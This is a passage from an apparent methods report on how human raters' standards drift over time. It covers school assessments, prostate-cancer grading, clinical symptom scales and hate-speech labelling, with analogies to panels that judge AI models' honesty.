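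Testing bodies often pick old answers by score, for example to have enough of the rare top ones. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that such selection can distort both the t statistic and the rate of exact agreement. Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by taking the old answers that earned a given score, comparing today's scores for them with the second scores that raters gave such answers in the original year, and combining the results across all scores. In simulations without drift, the ordinary t test produced far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of answers at each score, while the corrected tests produced them only about 2% of the time. A company that kept only its old model's worst transcripts would have the same problem, since some of them would score better on a second reading even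 if its raters had not drifted.

### How exact agreement can hide a shift

NAEP also checks how often the new score is identical to the old one. It compares this rate with how often two raters agreed in the earlier year, since today's raters are unlikely to agree with the earlier raters much more often than those raters agreed with each other. NAEP's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency* requires the new rate to be within 8 percent of the earlier one for two- and three-point items, and within 10 percent for four- to six-point items. If these are percentage points and the earlier raters agreed on 90% of answers to a three-point item, today's raters must match at least 82% of the old scores.

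There is a second requirement because some agreement comes from luck. If nine answers in ten are right, two raters who each marked 90% of answers right at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of those answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. NAEP's target is a kappa above 0.7 for two- and three-point items and above 0.6 for longer scales.

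Neither figure shows whether raters have become stricter or more lenient. In the invented example below, two teams each rescore 200 old answers to a question worth one point.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as before | 188 | 188 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6 | 0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Exact agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Change in share marked right | none | −6 points |
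| t | 0 | −3.6 |

Team A scores a little inconsistently, and Team B has become stricter. Both teams have the same rate of exact agreement, but the t test distinguishes them. Because the t test misses changes that cancel out in the mean, NAEP needs both checks.

NAEP's published figures for rescoring after a long interval include only the agreement measures. In 2020, raters rescored answers from 2012 to three reading questions for nine-year-olds, with 1,000 answers per question. NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* (2024) reports exact agreement of 77%, 93% and 83%, with kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69. Each question has four or five possible scores, so the minimum kappa is 0.6. All three meet it, the first narrowly, which is a good result after eight years. But if every disagreement on the first question had been a score one point lower in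 2020, the average would have fallen by 0.23 points and agreement would still have been 77%. NAEP's supervisors would have seen this shift in the t test, but readers can't detect it from the published figures.

### Results from dozens of countries

Two international surveys use the same idea in many languages. TIMSS tests mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades, and PIRLS tests reading in the fourth. Bristol, Mullis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reviewing the PIRLS 2021 Achievement Item Statistics* that after PIRLS 2016, countries sent scored test booklets to Hamburg, where staff scanned and stored them. In 2021, each country's raters rescored 200 of its old answers to each of 18 questions. Johansone (2023) adds in *Survey Operations Procedures for PIRLS 2021* that the old answers were part of the main scoring work and that everyone who scored the reused questions had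 to take part, so a country couldn't give the check only to its best raters.

The results below show how often new scores exactly matched old ones. They come from the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *PIRLS 2021 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human-Scored Items* (2023) and its counterpart for mathematics and science, *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*.

| Survey | International average | Lowest country average | Lowest single question |
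|---|---|---|---|
| PIRLS 2021, reading | 94% | 84% (Kazakhstan) | 49% (Kazakhstan) |
| TIMSS 2019, mathematics, grade 4 | 97% | 93% (Saudi Arabia) | 67% (Georgia) |
| TIMSS 2019, mathematics, grade 8 | 96% | 88% (Canada) | 49% (South Korea) |
| TIMSS 2019, science, grade 4 | 91% | 81% (Saudi Arabia) | 62% (Oman) |
| TIMSS 2019, science, grade 8 | 91% | 86% (Oman, Russia) | 66% (Russia) |

The reading average was also 95% in both earlier rounds, according to the center's *PIRLS 2016 Trend Scoring Reliability for the Constructed Response Items* and *PIRLS 2011 Trend Scoring Reliability for the Constructed-response Items*.

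The most informative comparison is with raters who work at the same time. In PIRLS 2021, two raters from the same country agreed on 95% of current answers, so five years and a partly new workforce seem to have lowered agreement by about one percentage point. Raters from different countries agreed on 92.5% of a common set of English answers, so a country's raters agreed more, on average, with their own predecessors than with their colleagues abroad.

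A high average can hide low agreement on a single question. In eighth-grade mathematics, South Korea's raters matched 94% of the old scores overall but only 49% on one question. A team that had become slightly stricter would be unlikely to disagree with half the old scores. It seems more likely that the two teams read the scoring guide differently, which would be easier to find and fix than a general change in severity.

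Since these tables report only exact agreement, they can't exclude a one-sided shift like Team B's. Six points would be a large error in a survey of this kind. On one multiple-choice question that PIRLS used in both 2016 and 2021, the average share of correct answers across 20 countries rose by just 0.9 points, from 70.1% to 71.0%. *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) describes another safeguard, in which analysts look for reused questions that have become easier or harder in many countries at once. This check could expose a misunderstanding that spread from the international training sessions, but it is less likely to catch a shift in one country.

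Raters can also agree on a score but disagree about the reason for it. On older TIMSS questions, raters record a second digit for the kind of answer, such as the method a pupil used or a common misconception. In eighth-grade mathematics, South Africa's raters matched at least 83% of the old scores on every question, but on one question they matched only 27% of the full codes because they classified the answers differently. An AI company that stores only its raters' verdicts would miss this kind of change, which might matter later, when the old and new reasons lead to different verdicts on a new model's answers.

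### Facts, essays and moral judgments

Raters agree with old scores more often in mathematics than in science. NAEP likewise expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a six-point piece of writing. Palermo and colleagues also found that raters' severity was steadier in mathematics than on essays.

A scoring guide can settle in advance how to score most short factual answers. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes guides that include examples of the least complete answer that still earns credit, so raters don't have to set that minimum themselves. Raters also learn to ignore grammar and spelling. In 2023 computers, rather than raters, scored about 80% of TIMSS questions, and a fixed rule for recognising a correct number will give the same result decades later.

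Even a simple drawing can leave some doubt about the right score, though. When pupils had to complete a shape that met three conditions, experts reviewed the borderline drawings and changed the computer's score for 3.3% of responses. Essays leave far more doubt, because the rater has to weigh organisation against evidence and style, and no set of examples covers every combination.

Disagreement also makes drift harder to measure. Suppose raters differ from the old scores by one point on 3% of short answers and on 40% of essays, with half the differences upwards and half downwards. To measure the average change with a standard error of 0.025 points, a survey would have to rescore about 48 short answers but 640 essays.

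Judgments of an AI model's values have elements of both. A guide can define an invented citation as a false statement, and raters can check for one much the same way in any year. It is harder to write a rule for how much bad news a frightened patient should hear at once. Examples would help with similar cases, but the other scores depend on what the rater thinks candour requires, so they are the most likely to shift if raters' own views change. An evaluator could score the two parts separately, so that a stable result on invented citations doesn't make a trend in candour look more reliable than it is.

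### Are raters only being taught to repeat old scores?

NAEP trains its raters on old answers with known scores, tests them on old answers and retrains them when they fail, so their agreement with the old scores is expected. The agreement figures describe raters after correction and don't show how far the same people would have drifted without it. They therefore don't prove that people's standards are naturally stable.

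A stronger version of the objection is that raters remember the scores, which could happen if supervisors used the same answers for practice and for the test. Raters are unlikely to remember the scores of 1,000 answers to one question, and PIRLS offers better evidence against the objection. Its raters learn from sample answers that the international trainers chose, along with any their own country adds, then rescore 200 answers per question from their country's old booklets. They match 94% of those scores, so they must have learned something that carries over to answers they haven't practised on. A company could make sure its raters aren't relying on memory by keeping some stored transcripts out of rater training.

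A school survey has its raters rescore stored answers to teach them the old standard. To measure whether nine-year-olds read better in 2020 than in 2012, NAEP needs raters who score the 2020 answers as the 2012 raters would have, even if they think that standard is too generous.

Rescoring old answers can't show that the old standard was a good one. If the 2012 raters gave credit for answers that only sounded plausible, the 2020 raters will learn to do the same, and their scores will agree closely. Science teachers can check the right answer to a question without relying on any rater. Tact and honesty have no answer key, so the standard can only be checked against people's considered views, which raters are trained to set aside.

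Suppose a company's first panel had no objection to flattery, but most people have since come to see it as a form of dishonesty. If the company trains a new panel on the old scores, the new raters learn to apply the first panel's standard. The company can then tell whether its latest model has improved by that standard, but not whether people today find the model honest. To learn that too, it would need a second group of raters who have never seen the old scores.

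The old standard may also not cover new material. When pupils give kinds of answers that earlier raters never saw, NAEP's trainers decide how the guide applies and add a note for their successors. Each note reasonably extends the standard, but trainers can't use stored scores to confirm that the original raters would have agreed with it. Pupils' answers to a fixed question probably change slowly, but AI models gain new abilities between releases. A panel could therefore match every old score on chat transcripts and still have to invent a standard for judging a model that spends a day working unsupervised.

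Sometimes an assessment changes too much for rescoring to help. When NAEP moved its writing test to computers in 2011, it started a new scale that can't be compared with earlier years, and it published no cross-year agreement figures for writing. School surveys also train raters to keep their standard constant, so evidence of how far a standard moves without that training has to come from other sources, such as doctors who reread their own old slides.

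## Clinical raters who reread old slides or were recertified

Pathologists grade a cancer by looking at thin slices of it under a microscope. Hospitals keep the slides for years, so researchers can have someone grade the same tissue again long after the diagnosis. Before trend rescoring in school surveys, raters practise until they reproduce the old scores. Doctors don't normally do this with old slides, so a second reading can show how far a grading standard moves without that training. Researchers can also find out which patients died of their cancer, which doesn't depend on anyone's grading.

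### Slides from 1990 to 1992, read again a decade later

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score. They grade each of the two main growth patterns in the tissue from 1 (almost normal) to 5 (almost no normal structure left), then add the two grades. The total runs from 2 to 10, and a higher score means the cancer is more likely to spread.

By the early 2000s, low scores for prostate cancer had almost disappeared from American pathology reports. Either men were getting more dangerous cancers or pathologists were grading the same cancers more severely. To find out which, Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues collected the biopsy slides of 1,858 Connecticut men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992 (*Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon*, 2005). An experienced pathologist reread the slides between 2002 and 2004 without knowing the original scores.

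The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. The pathologist gave 55% of the slides a higher score than before, 14% a lower one and 31% the same one. The tissue was the same, so the cancers could not have changed. Pathologists were applying the scoring system differently, although according to UConn Health Center's press release *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005), nobody had altered it in the previous decade.

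Albertsen suggested that pathologists may hesitate to give a biopsy a low score because they keep seeing tumours scored higher after surgery. A biopsy needle takes small samples and can miss the worst part of a tumour. When a surgeon later removes the prostate, a pathologist examines the whole tumour and often gives it a higher score.

If that is what happened, the pathologists learned something true about biopsies, but their scores also changed slightly in meaning. A 4 used to describe the tissue on the slide, so a pathologist who avoids giving a 4 because the rest of the tumour is probably worse is partly scoring tissue that isn't on the slide. Similarly, raters of AI models who have read news reports about a chatbot's hidden faults might mark down a harmless transcript because of what they suspect the model does elsewhere.

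### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Moving patients from one group to another can improve the average outcome in both groups, although no patient does any better. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian who is supposed to have joked that when people left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states.

In a hypothetical example, six men have different risks of dying from their cancer within ten years. A pathologist first puts three in a low-score group and three in a high-score group. The pathologist then becomes stricter and moves the man with an 8% risk from the low group to the high one.

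| | Low-score group | High-score group | All six men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1%, 3%, 8% (average 4%) | 20%, 30%, 40% (average 30%) | 17% |
| Stricter reading | 1%, 3% (average 2%) | 8%, 20%, 30%, 40% (average 24.5%) | 17% |

The man who moved had the highest risk in the low group and now has the lowest in the high group, so the average risk falls in both. The average risk for all six men is still 17%.

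The Connecticut men with a score of 6 show the effect in real data. Under the original readings, this group had 53 deaths from prostate cancer in 4,380.8 man-years of follow-up, or 12.1 per thousand man-years. Under the new readings, it had 74 deaths in 8,065.8 man-years, or 9.2 per thousand. The death rate for "Gleason 6" fell by 24% after the slides were reread because many men with less dangerous cancers had moved into the group from scores of 2 to 5, and some with more dangerous cancers had moved out to 7 or above.

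Researchers who compare survival in two periods often standardise for the score, so that a period with more high-grade cancers doesn't look worse for that reason alone. They calculate the death rate at each score, then average the rates using the same mix of scores for both periods. In the invented example, weighting the two groups equally gives a death rate of 17% under the first reading and 13.25% under the stricter one, an apparent improvement of 22%. For the Connecticut men, the standardised death rate was 28% lower under the new readings, even though the men and the deaths were the same.

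A hospital that compared its 2004 patients with 1991 patients who had the same scores could easily have credited its surgeons with that 28%. Albertsen warned of "a false sense of therapeutic accomplishment" and told Urology Times that, because "the yardstick has changed", anyone who compares new patients with earlier ones should have the old slides reread.

The same error could occur in a values evaluation. Suppose a company's raters sort conversations into minor and serious breaches of honesty, and the company tracks the complaint rate in each group. If the raters become stricter, they will move the worst of the minor breaches into the serious group. Complaint rates will then fall in both groups, even if the model is no more honest and users complain just as often overall.

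A comparison within a single period is safer. The Scandinavian trial SPCG-4 randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to surgery or watchful waiting, so a strict pathologist would have affected both groups alike. An editorial in BJU International therefore accepts the trial's main conclusions, but it puts less weight on the finding that surgery helped men about equally whatever their Gleason score, because pathologists now give those scores to different cancers.

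### How much of the shift belongs to one referee?

The average increase of 0.85 points comes from one referee pathologist's readings. With 1,858 slides, chance differences between slides hardly affect it, but another pathologist might have produced a different figure. Albertsen and colleagues had two more pathologists read a 10% sample as a check. On average, one scored 0.66 points lower than the referee, and the other scored 0.4 points higher.

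If the sample was typical, the first check reader would have found an increase of only about 0.2 points, and the second an increase of about 1.25. All three readers gave higher scores than the original readings, but by widely different amounts, and the 28% drop in mortality would also have been different with another referee.

Three readers are also very few for estimating how pathologists in general had changed. Their average increase is 0.76 points, but if they are treated as a random sample of the pathologists of their day, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.1, which includes no change. Adding rereaders would narrow this interval much more than having the same three reread another thousand slides.

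The original scores came from the pathologists who diagnosed the men, and the referee was not one of them. In a later article for Urology Times, Albertsen's group says the referee had "worked extensively with Dr. Gleason", who devised the system. Such an expert might have scored the slides higher than those pathologists even in 1991, in which case part of the 0.85 is unrelated to the passage of time.

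Albertsen and colleagues could have tested this by having the referee also reread slides that ordinary pathologists had first graded in 2004. If the referee had scored these 0.85 points higher too, the gap would have been a difference between the expert and ordinary pathologists. If the gap had disappeared, ordinary pathologists would have to have moved towards the referee's standard. A company that asks an ethicist to rescore transcripts first scored by an earlier panel of crowd workers needs the same comparison, using transcripts scored by a recent panel, before it calls the difference drift.

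### Sweden before and after new grading rules

Sweden's national register, to which doctors report all new prostate cancers, provides evidence that ordinary pathologists did change how they scored. In *Gleason inflation 1998-2011*, Danneman, Drevin and colleagues (2014) analysed the scores of 97,168 men diagnosed by needle biopsy. In 1998, 27% of the men had a score between 2 and 5. By 2011, only 1% did, so pathologists were in practice using only five of the scale's nine possible scores.

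The raw share of high scores, from 7 to 10, rose from 52% before 2005 to 57% afterwards. But the cancers had also changed, since doctors were finding more of them early. Danneman and colleagues therefore standardised the figures to the 1998 mix of patients, using cancer stage and the blood level of the protein PSA. After this adjustment, the share of high scores rose from 59% to 72%. The raw figures had hidden more than half of the increase because milder cancers lowered scores while stricter grading raised them.

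An international meeting of pathologists revised the Gleason system in 2005, so part of the increase reflects new rules rather than drift. The figures for two kinds of patient help to separate the effect of the new rules from drift.

| Share of men with a score of 7 to 10 | 1998 | Average before 2005 | Average after 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cancers, by stage and PSA | 16% | 19% | 33% | 40% |
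| High-risk cancers, by stage and PSA | 65% | 78% | 90% | 94% |

Among low-risk cancers, most of the increase came after the revision. Among high-risk cancers, the average before 2005 was already 13 points above the 1998 figure, so pathologists had been giving more high scores for years before the revision. The drift may even have partly caused the revision, if the experts wrote down what many of their colleagues were already doing. An evaluator who assumes that standards changed only when a new guideline came out could therefore attribute too much of the change to the guideline.

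The Swedish evidence is less direct than the Connecticut evidence because nobody reread the slides. If urologists took more samples from each prostate in 2011 than in 1998, pathologists had more chances to find a dangerous patch in men with the same stage and PSA. The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The Connecticut study had few rereaders, but it compared scores for the same tissue. Sweden's scores were for different tissue, but they came from routine work across the whole country.

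The change affected treatment. Doctors offer some men with low scores active surveillance, which means regular tests and no immediate surgery or radiotherapy. When pathologists stop giving low scores, fewer men qualify, even though the written rule is the same. Similarly, if a company released a model only if it scored at least 7 for honesty, and its raters were becoming more severe, the company would in effect be applying a stricter rule each year.

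### Retesting practitioners on written cases

Mental health care has no slides to keep, so testers often use written cases. The Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS) measures how badly a child's problems interfere with life at school, at home and elsewhere. A practitioner gives 0, 10, 20 or 30 points on each of eight subscales, for a total between 0 and 240. Since 2000, Ontario has required children's mental health services to measure outcomes, and it chose the CAFAS for this purpose.

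Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, followed 315 practitioners who had attended a two-day workshop. The practitioners scored ten written cases based on real children. The scale's author and a psychiatrist had already agreed on the right scores for these cases. One year and three years later, the practitioners received ten more cases by email.

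The average correlation between the practitioners' total scores and the experts' was .990 at first, .989 after one year and .986 after three. Correlations on individual subscales changed in both directions. Over the three years, the correlation rose from .956 to .982 for problems at school and fell from .983 to .962 for disturbed thinking. For behaviour towards others, it fell from .953 to .885 after a year, then recovered to .945. Barwick and colleagues caution that some of these changes may be spurious, because they ran many tests and the changes showed little pattern.

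The figures suggest that practitioners remembered how to tell a mildly affected child from a severely affected one. They don't show whether the practitioners had become stricter or more lenient, because a uniform shift leaves a correlation unchanged, as it did for the three transcript raters in the first section. The formula shows that a change of scale can go unnoticed too:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

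Here x is an expert's score for a case, y is the practitioner's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Subtracting the same number from all of a practitioner's scores does not change y − ȳ, and halving them all halves both the numerator and denominator. The practitioners in this invented example all score the same four cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | Correlation with experts |
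|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 100 | |
| Anna | 20 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Carla | 50 | 70 | 130 | 150 | 100 | .98 |

Anna underestimates every child's problems by 20 points, and Ben underestimates them by half. Carla is right on average and never more than 10 points out, but her ratings have the lowest correlation with the experts'. An evaluator who used correlation to check for drift would therefore suspect Carla, the most accurate of the three. Reporting the average signed difference from the experts would solve most of the problem, since it is −20 for Anna, −50 for Ben and zero for Carla.

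Ontario's certification test is stricter than a correlation requirement because practitioners must match the experts' scores exactly on at least eight of ten cases for each subscale. Anyone who scored every case one step too low would fail, but a practitioner who scored two cases in ten one step too low on every subscale would pass, with total scores 16 points too low on average.

Barwick and colleagues also note that written cases are easier to score than real ones. In earlier research they cite, reliability on the same scale was .90 for written cases and .66 for material from actual case files. A values panel might similarly do well on short, clear test transcripts but drift unnoticed on the long, ambiguous ones that make up most of its work.

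### The people who did not come back

All 315 practitioners took the test after one year, but only 193 took it after three. Those who dropped out were on average better educated than those who stayed. Of another 140 practitioners trained by their own organisations, only 32 were left at the end.

The three-year figure of .986 covers only the people who remained. If the 122 who left would have averaged .95, the figure for the original group would have been about .97. Barwick and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and other differences, and still found a fall of only .003 in the group of 315. The known differences are therefore an unlikely source of error, but the adjustment can't correct for unrecorded ones, such as whether people left because they found the scale hard to use.

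Dropout could matter more on a panel that judges AI models. A rater who has come to disagree with the company's idea of honesty may find the work unpleasant and resign. The raters who stay would then be those whose views have changed least, so a retest would understate how much the original panel had drifted. To limit this error, the company could pay departing raters to score the stored transcripts one last time.

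### Scoring recorded interviews a second time

Antidepressant trials depend on interviews in which a clinician scores ten symptoms, such as sadness and poor sleep, from 0 to 6 each on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, for a total of 0 to 60. An interview can't be repeated because the patient's condition changes between visits, but a recording of it stays the same and can be scored again.

In *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (2019), Targum and Catania analysed 3,736 interviews from five trials. Clinicians recorded each interview with a digital pen that also copied their notes. A second rater then scored the recording without knowing the clinic, the visit or the first score. Targum and Catania both worked for Bracket, a company that provides this kind of monitoring.

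The clinicians scored only 0.22 points higher than the independent raters on average. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was .947. In 6.7% of interviews, the scores were more than six points apart. Staff phoned and retrained the clinicians whose scores were often far from the independent raters' scores, and removed three who didn't improve.

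On average, the clinicians scored patients 0.96 points higher than the independent raters did at screening, but 0.20 points lower at the final visit. Trials admit only patients whose depression is severe enough, so clinicians may have rounded scores up to get people in. The overall average difference of 0.22 doesn't show this 1.16-point change between visits. The change would have made a drug that did nothing appear to reduce depression by about the same amount, but it would have done so for the placebo too.

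The correlation between raters also depends on how much the cases differ. The intraclass correlation was .833 just before treatment began and .952 during treatment, although large disagreements were almost as common during treatment (6.3% of interviews) as before it (6.8%). The main difference was that the patients varied more. They were all quite depressed before treatment, but during it some recovered and others didn't, and the standard deviation rose from 6.1 points to 11.2. Errors of the same size lower a correlation more when the patients are alike. An AI company could therefore see the correlation between its raters fall after a release that made all the transcripts similarly good, even if the raters were as careful as before.

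Targum and Catania put more emphasis on how the gap between the clinician's score and the independent score varied with the clinician's total. When that total was 40 or more, it was 2.75 points above the independent score on average. Between 30 and 39 it was 0.82 above, and between 10 and 19 it was 0.84 below. They suggest that clinicians in the room notice things that a recording doesn't capture.

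But much of this pattern would appear even if both groups had identical standards, because Targum and Catania sorted the interviews by the clinician's score. This distorts the comparison in the same way as choosing pupils' old answers by score. Given the correlation and averages they report, an interview the clinician scored 34 should get about 33.1 from the second rater, and one the clinician scored 15 should get about 15.6. These gaps of 0.9 and −0.6 are close to the reported ones. The reported gap is clearly larger than expected only for the most severely depressed patients.

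Because the second rater listened soon after the interview, this method would miss collective drift. Someone would have to rate the recordings again years later to look for it, as Albertsen did with the slides.

### When a patient gets a new rater

Alzheimer's trials can last for years, and some clinicians leave partway through. Two analyses by companies that work on such trials looked at what happens to scores when another rater takes over.

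In *Impact of Rater Change on Data Variability in ADAS-Cog and CDR Assessments*, Negash, Echevarria and colleagues (2023) used data from 13 trials to measure how much each patient's score changed between consecutive visits, regardless of direction. On a scale of dementia severity, scores changed by 1.02 points when the rater was the same and 1.26 when the rater was different. On a test of memory and thinking, the figures were 4.06 and 4.44. Because the analysis ignored direction, it can't show whether new raters were stricter. Rater changes may also have been more common when visits were further apart, which would give patients more time to get worse.

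Kott, Wang and Miller (2025), in *Impact of Rater Change on MMSE Data*, examined 11,084 assessments from 13 trials that used the MMSE, a 30-point test of mental functioning. They compared only the first two visits, before treatment could have any effect. When rises and falls in score could cancel out, a new rater made a difference of just 0.1 points, which could easily have been chance. But when they measured only the size of the change, a new rater significantly increased it in six of the 13 trials, by an average of 0.46 points.

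We would expect these results if new raters were about as likely to be stricter than their predecessors as more lenient. Individual patients' scores vary more, but the trial average barely changes. This is reassuring for panels with normal turnover, provided the replacements come from a similar population and have had the same training.

Keeping the same rater can also affect scores, because a clinician who has met a patient before may score that patient differently from a clinician who has not. *Repeated Rater-Subject Contacts in Measurement of Change* describes an experiment in which three clinicians each followed some patients throughout and met others for the first time at later assessments. Earlier meetings had no general effect on the scores, although the researchers had expected one. On two groups of symptoms, however, the largest source of variation was the combination of the clinician,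 the time of the assessment and whether the clinician and patient had met before. Familiarity seems to have influenced the clinicians in different ways at different times, so no single correction would have removed its effect.

### What deaths add to a rereading

Albertsen and colleagues had data on deaths, which don't depend on any rater's standard. The exam boards and school surveys had no such outcome. From scores alone, Albertsen and colleagues could have said only that the new readings were higher. With the deaths, they could also show that a man scored 6 in the new readings was at lower risk than a man scored 6 in the old ones.

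An outcome such as death can also help distinguish a stricter rater from a more accurate one. Suppose that under the old readings, 12 in every thousand men with a score of 6 die each year, and 14 in every thousand with a 7. Under new readings of the same slides, the figures are 9 and 20. The new readings separate dangerous cancers from less dangerous ones much better. If pathologists had merely added a point to every score, each death rate would belong to a score one point higher, but the scores would predict death exactly as well as before.

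For the same reason, deaths can't show which standard is right. A scale on which the least dangerous cancers score 2 and one on which they score 6 can predict deaths equally well, as long as doctors know which one they are using. Even with data on deaths, researchers still need to reread old slides. If fewer men with a score of 6 died in 2004 than in 1991, the cause could have been better treatment or stricter grading, and researchers could find out which only by rereading the slides from 1991.

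Symptom ratings have weaker checks. Barwick and colleagues compared practitioners' scores with scores agreed on by two experts, which were also judgments. Targum and Catania compared clinicians with independent raters and found that they agreed in 91% of cases on whether a patient had responded to treatment. This shows that two groups with similar training reach similar conclusions, but both groups could still be wrong.

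A panel that judges an AI model's values usually has no outcome to check its scores against. Some breaches have consequences a company could trace, such as a user losing money after following invented advice. Complaints are easier to collect, but users decide whether to complain by their own standards, which may drift along with the panel's. Much of what raters mark down as dishonest causes no harm that anyone could record. If a chatbot overpraises a bad poem and the poet leaves happy, no later event will show whether 4 or 7 was the right score.

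## Content moderators and hate-speech labellers

Content moderators decide whether posts may stay on a social network. Hate-speech labellers mark posts as hateful or not, usually so that researchers can train software to detect them. Both jobs resemble judging harm in an AI model's answers more closely than grading essays or tumours does, because the rater reads someone else's words, decides whether they would hurt or degrade anyone, and rarely learns what happened next.

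A moderator starts from a written policy, which might ban comparing people to vermin because of their religion. Examples show how the policy applies to typical posts, but moderators have to use their own judgment on the rest. Suppose someone writes "here they come again" under a photo of people leaving a mosque. The policy doesn't mention the phrase, so the moderator has to guess what the writer meant and how the people in the photo would take it. The moderator's judgment can change without leaving the kind of record that an edit to the policy would.

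### When the same people label the same posts again

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran measured how often people repeat their own hate-speech labels in *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability in hate speech labelling* (2023). Abercrombie and colleagues call the result remarkably similar to that of their separate two-week experiment, which used the same recruitment platform and a comparable interval. On that experiment's offensive-language task, people repeated 74.4% of their earlier labels, while two different people agreed on 68.3%.

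These rates don't show whether the labellers became stricter, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With sixteen people and fifty posts, about 205 of 800 labels changed. If 140 of them changed to "offensive" and 65 changed the other way, the share of offensive labels rose by more than 9 points. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, a simple test for drift is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

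A z beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 205 changes, reaching that level requires about 29 more changes in one direction than in the other, which would shift the share of offensive labels by 3.6 points. The difference needed is actually larger, because changes by the same person or on the same post tend to be correlated. Abercrombie and colleagues report how often labels changed, but not how many changed in each direction.

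In the study, labellers agreed with one another but not with their own earlier labels on 14% of the offence posts. A shared change in values would produce this pattern, which was more common for offence than for the other three tasks. But it appeared in only seven offence posts, and two weeks is a short time for values to change.

Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval between ratings grew, one over a week to a month and the other over minutes to days. Memory may explain part of the fall, since someone who sees a post again after ten minutes may remember their answer. Yet more than a quarter of the papers Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed don't give the interval. For machine-written text, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that existing evaluation benchmarks contain no data on whether human raters agree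 with themselves.

Some labellers are also much more consistent than others. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) analysed 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that 83 native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, self-agreement was above 0.6 in most languages. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets, and their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76. If the more consistent labeller replaced the other on a panel, the panel's labels would become more consistent even though nobody's standard had changed.

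### A steady total that hid several changes

A study of manipulation gives better evidence on the direction of drift. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. They chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

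The group applied 1,821 technique labels the first time and 1,816 the second, but on average it repeated only 65% of its original labels for a technique. The experts labelled more techniques per dialogue the second time (2.29, up from 2.06), while the others labelled fewer (2.51, down from 2.68). The group applied the label "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often.

Some changes ran mostly in one direction. When the labellers described what might happen to the teenager, 335 descriptions moved towards treating the harm as possible and 74 towards treating it as certain. A language model classified these changes without information about which round each description came from, and experts checked its classifications.

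This may not have been drift. After the first 30 dialogues, the organisers held a session to answer questions about the task, so the later changes may come from that session as well as from practice. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as growing competence, partly because an AI model given 30 labelled examples matched the panel's other labels slightly better when the examples came from the second reading (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). But the panel gave those other labels after the session too, so the match may be closer because both sets share a standard from the session, whether or not that standard is better.

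Concrete categories were the most stable. The labellers kept 75% of their labels for "Show disappointment", which a reader can point to in the text, but only 41% for "Liking". Even an expert can be very inconsistent when labels have no definitions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven undefined labels, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had devised the labels, yet self-agreement on them was only 0.17 to 0.29 after correction for chance. The boundaries between segments were much more stable, at 0.47 to 0.73.

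### Agreement within a minute and after a day

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) links agreement between annotators to the timing of their work. Three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, all of them students, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They worked through a training batch and seven main batches.

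The study measures agreement by Randolph's version of kappa. Cohen's version, which NAEP uses, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Randolph's treats every label as equally likely, so with five labels chance agreement is 20%:

kappa = (observed agreement − 0.2) / 0.8

The last column below converts each kappa back into the share of matching labels.

| Time between the first and last of the three labels | Tweets | Kappa | Matching pairs of labels |
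|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

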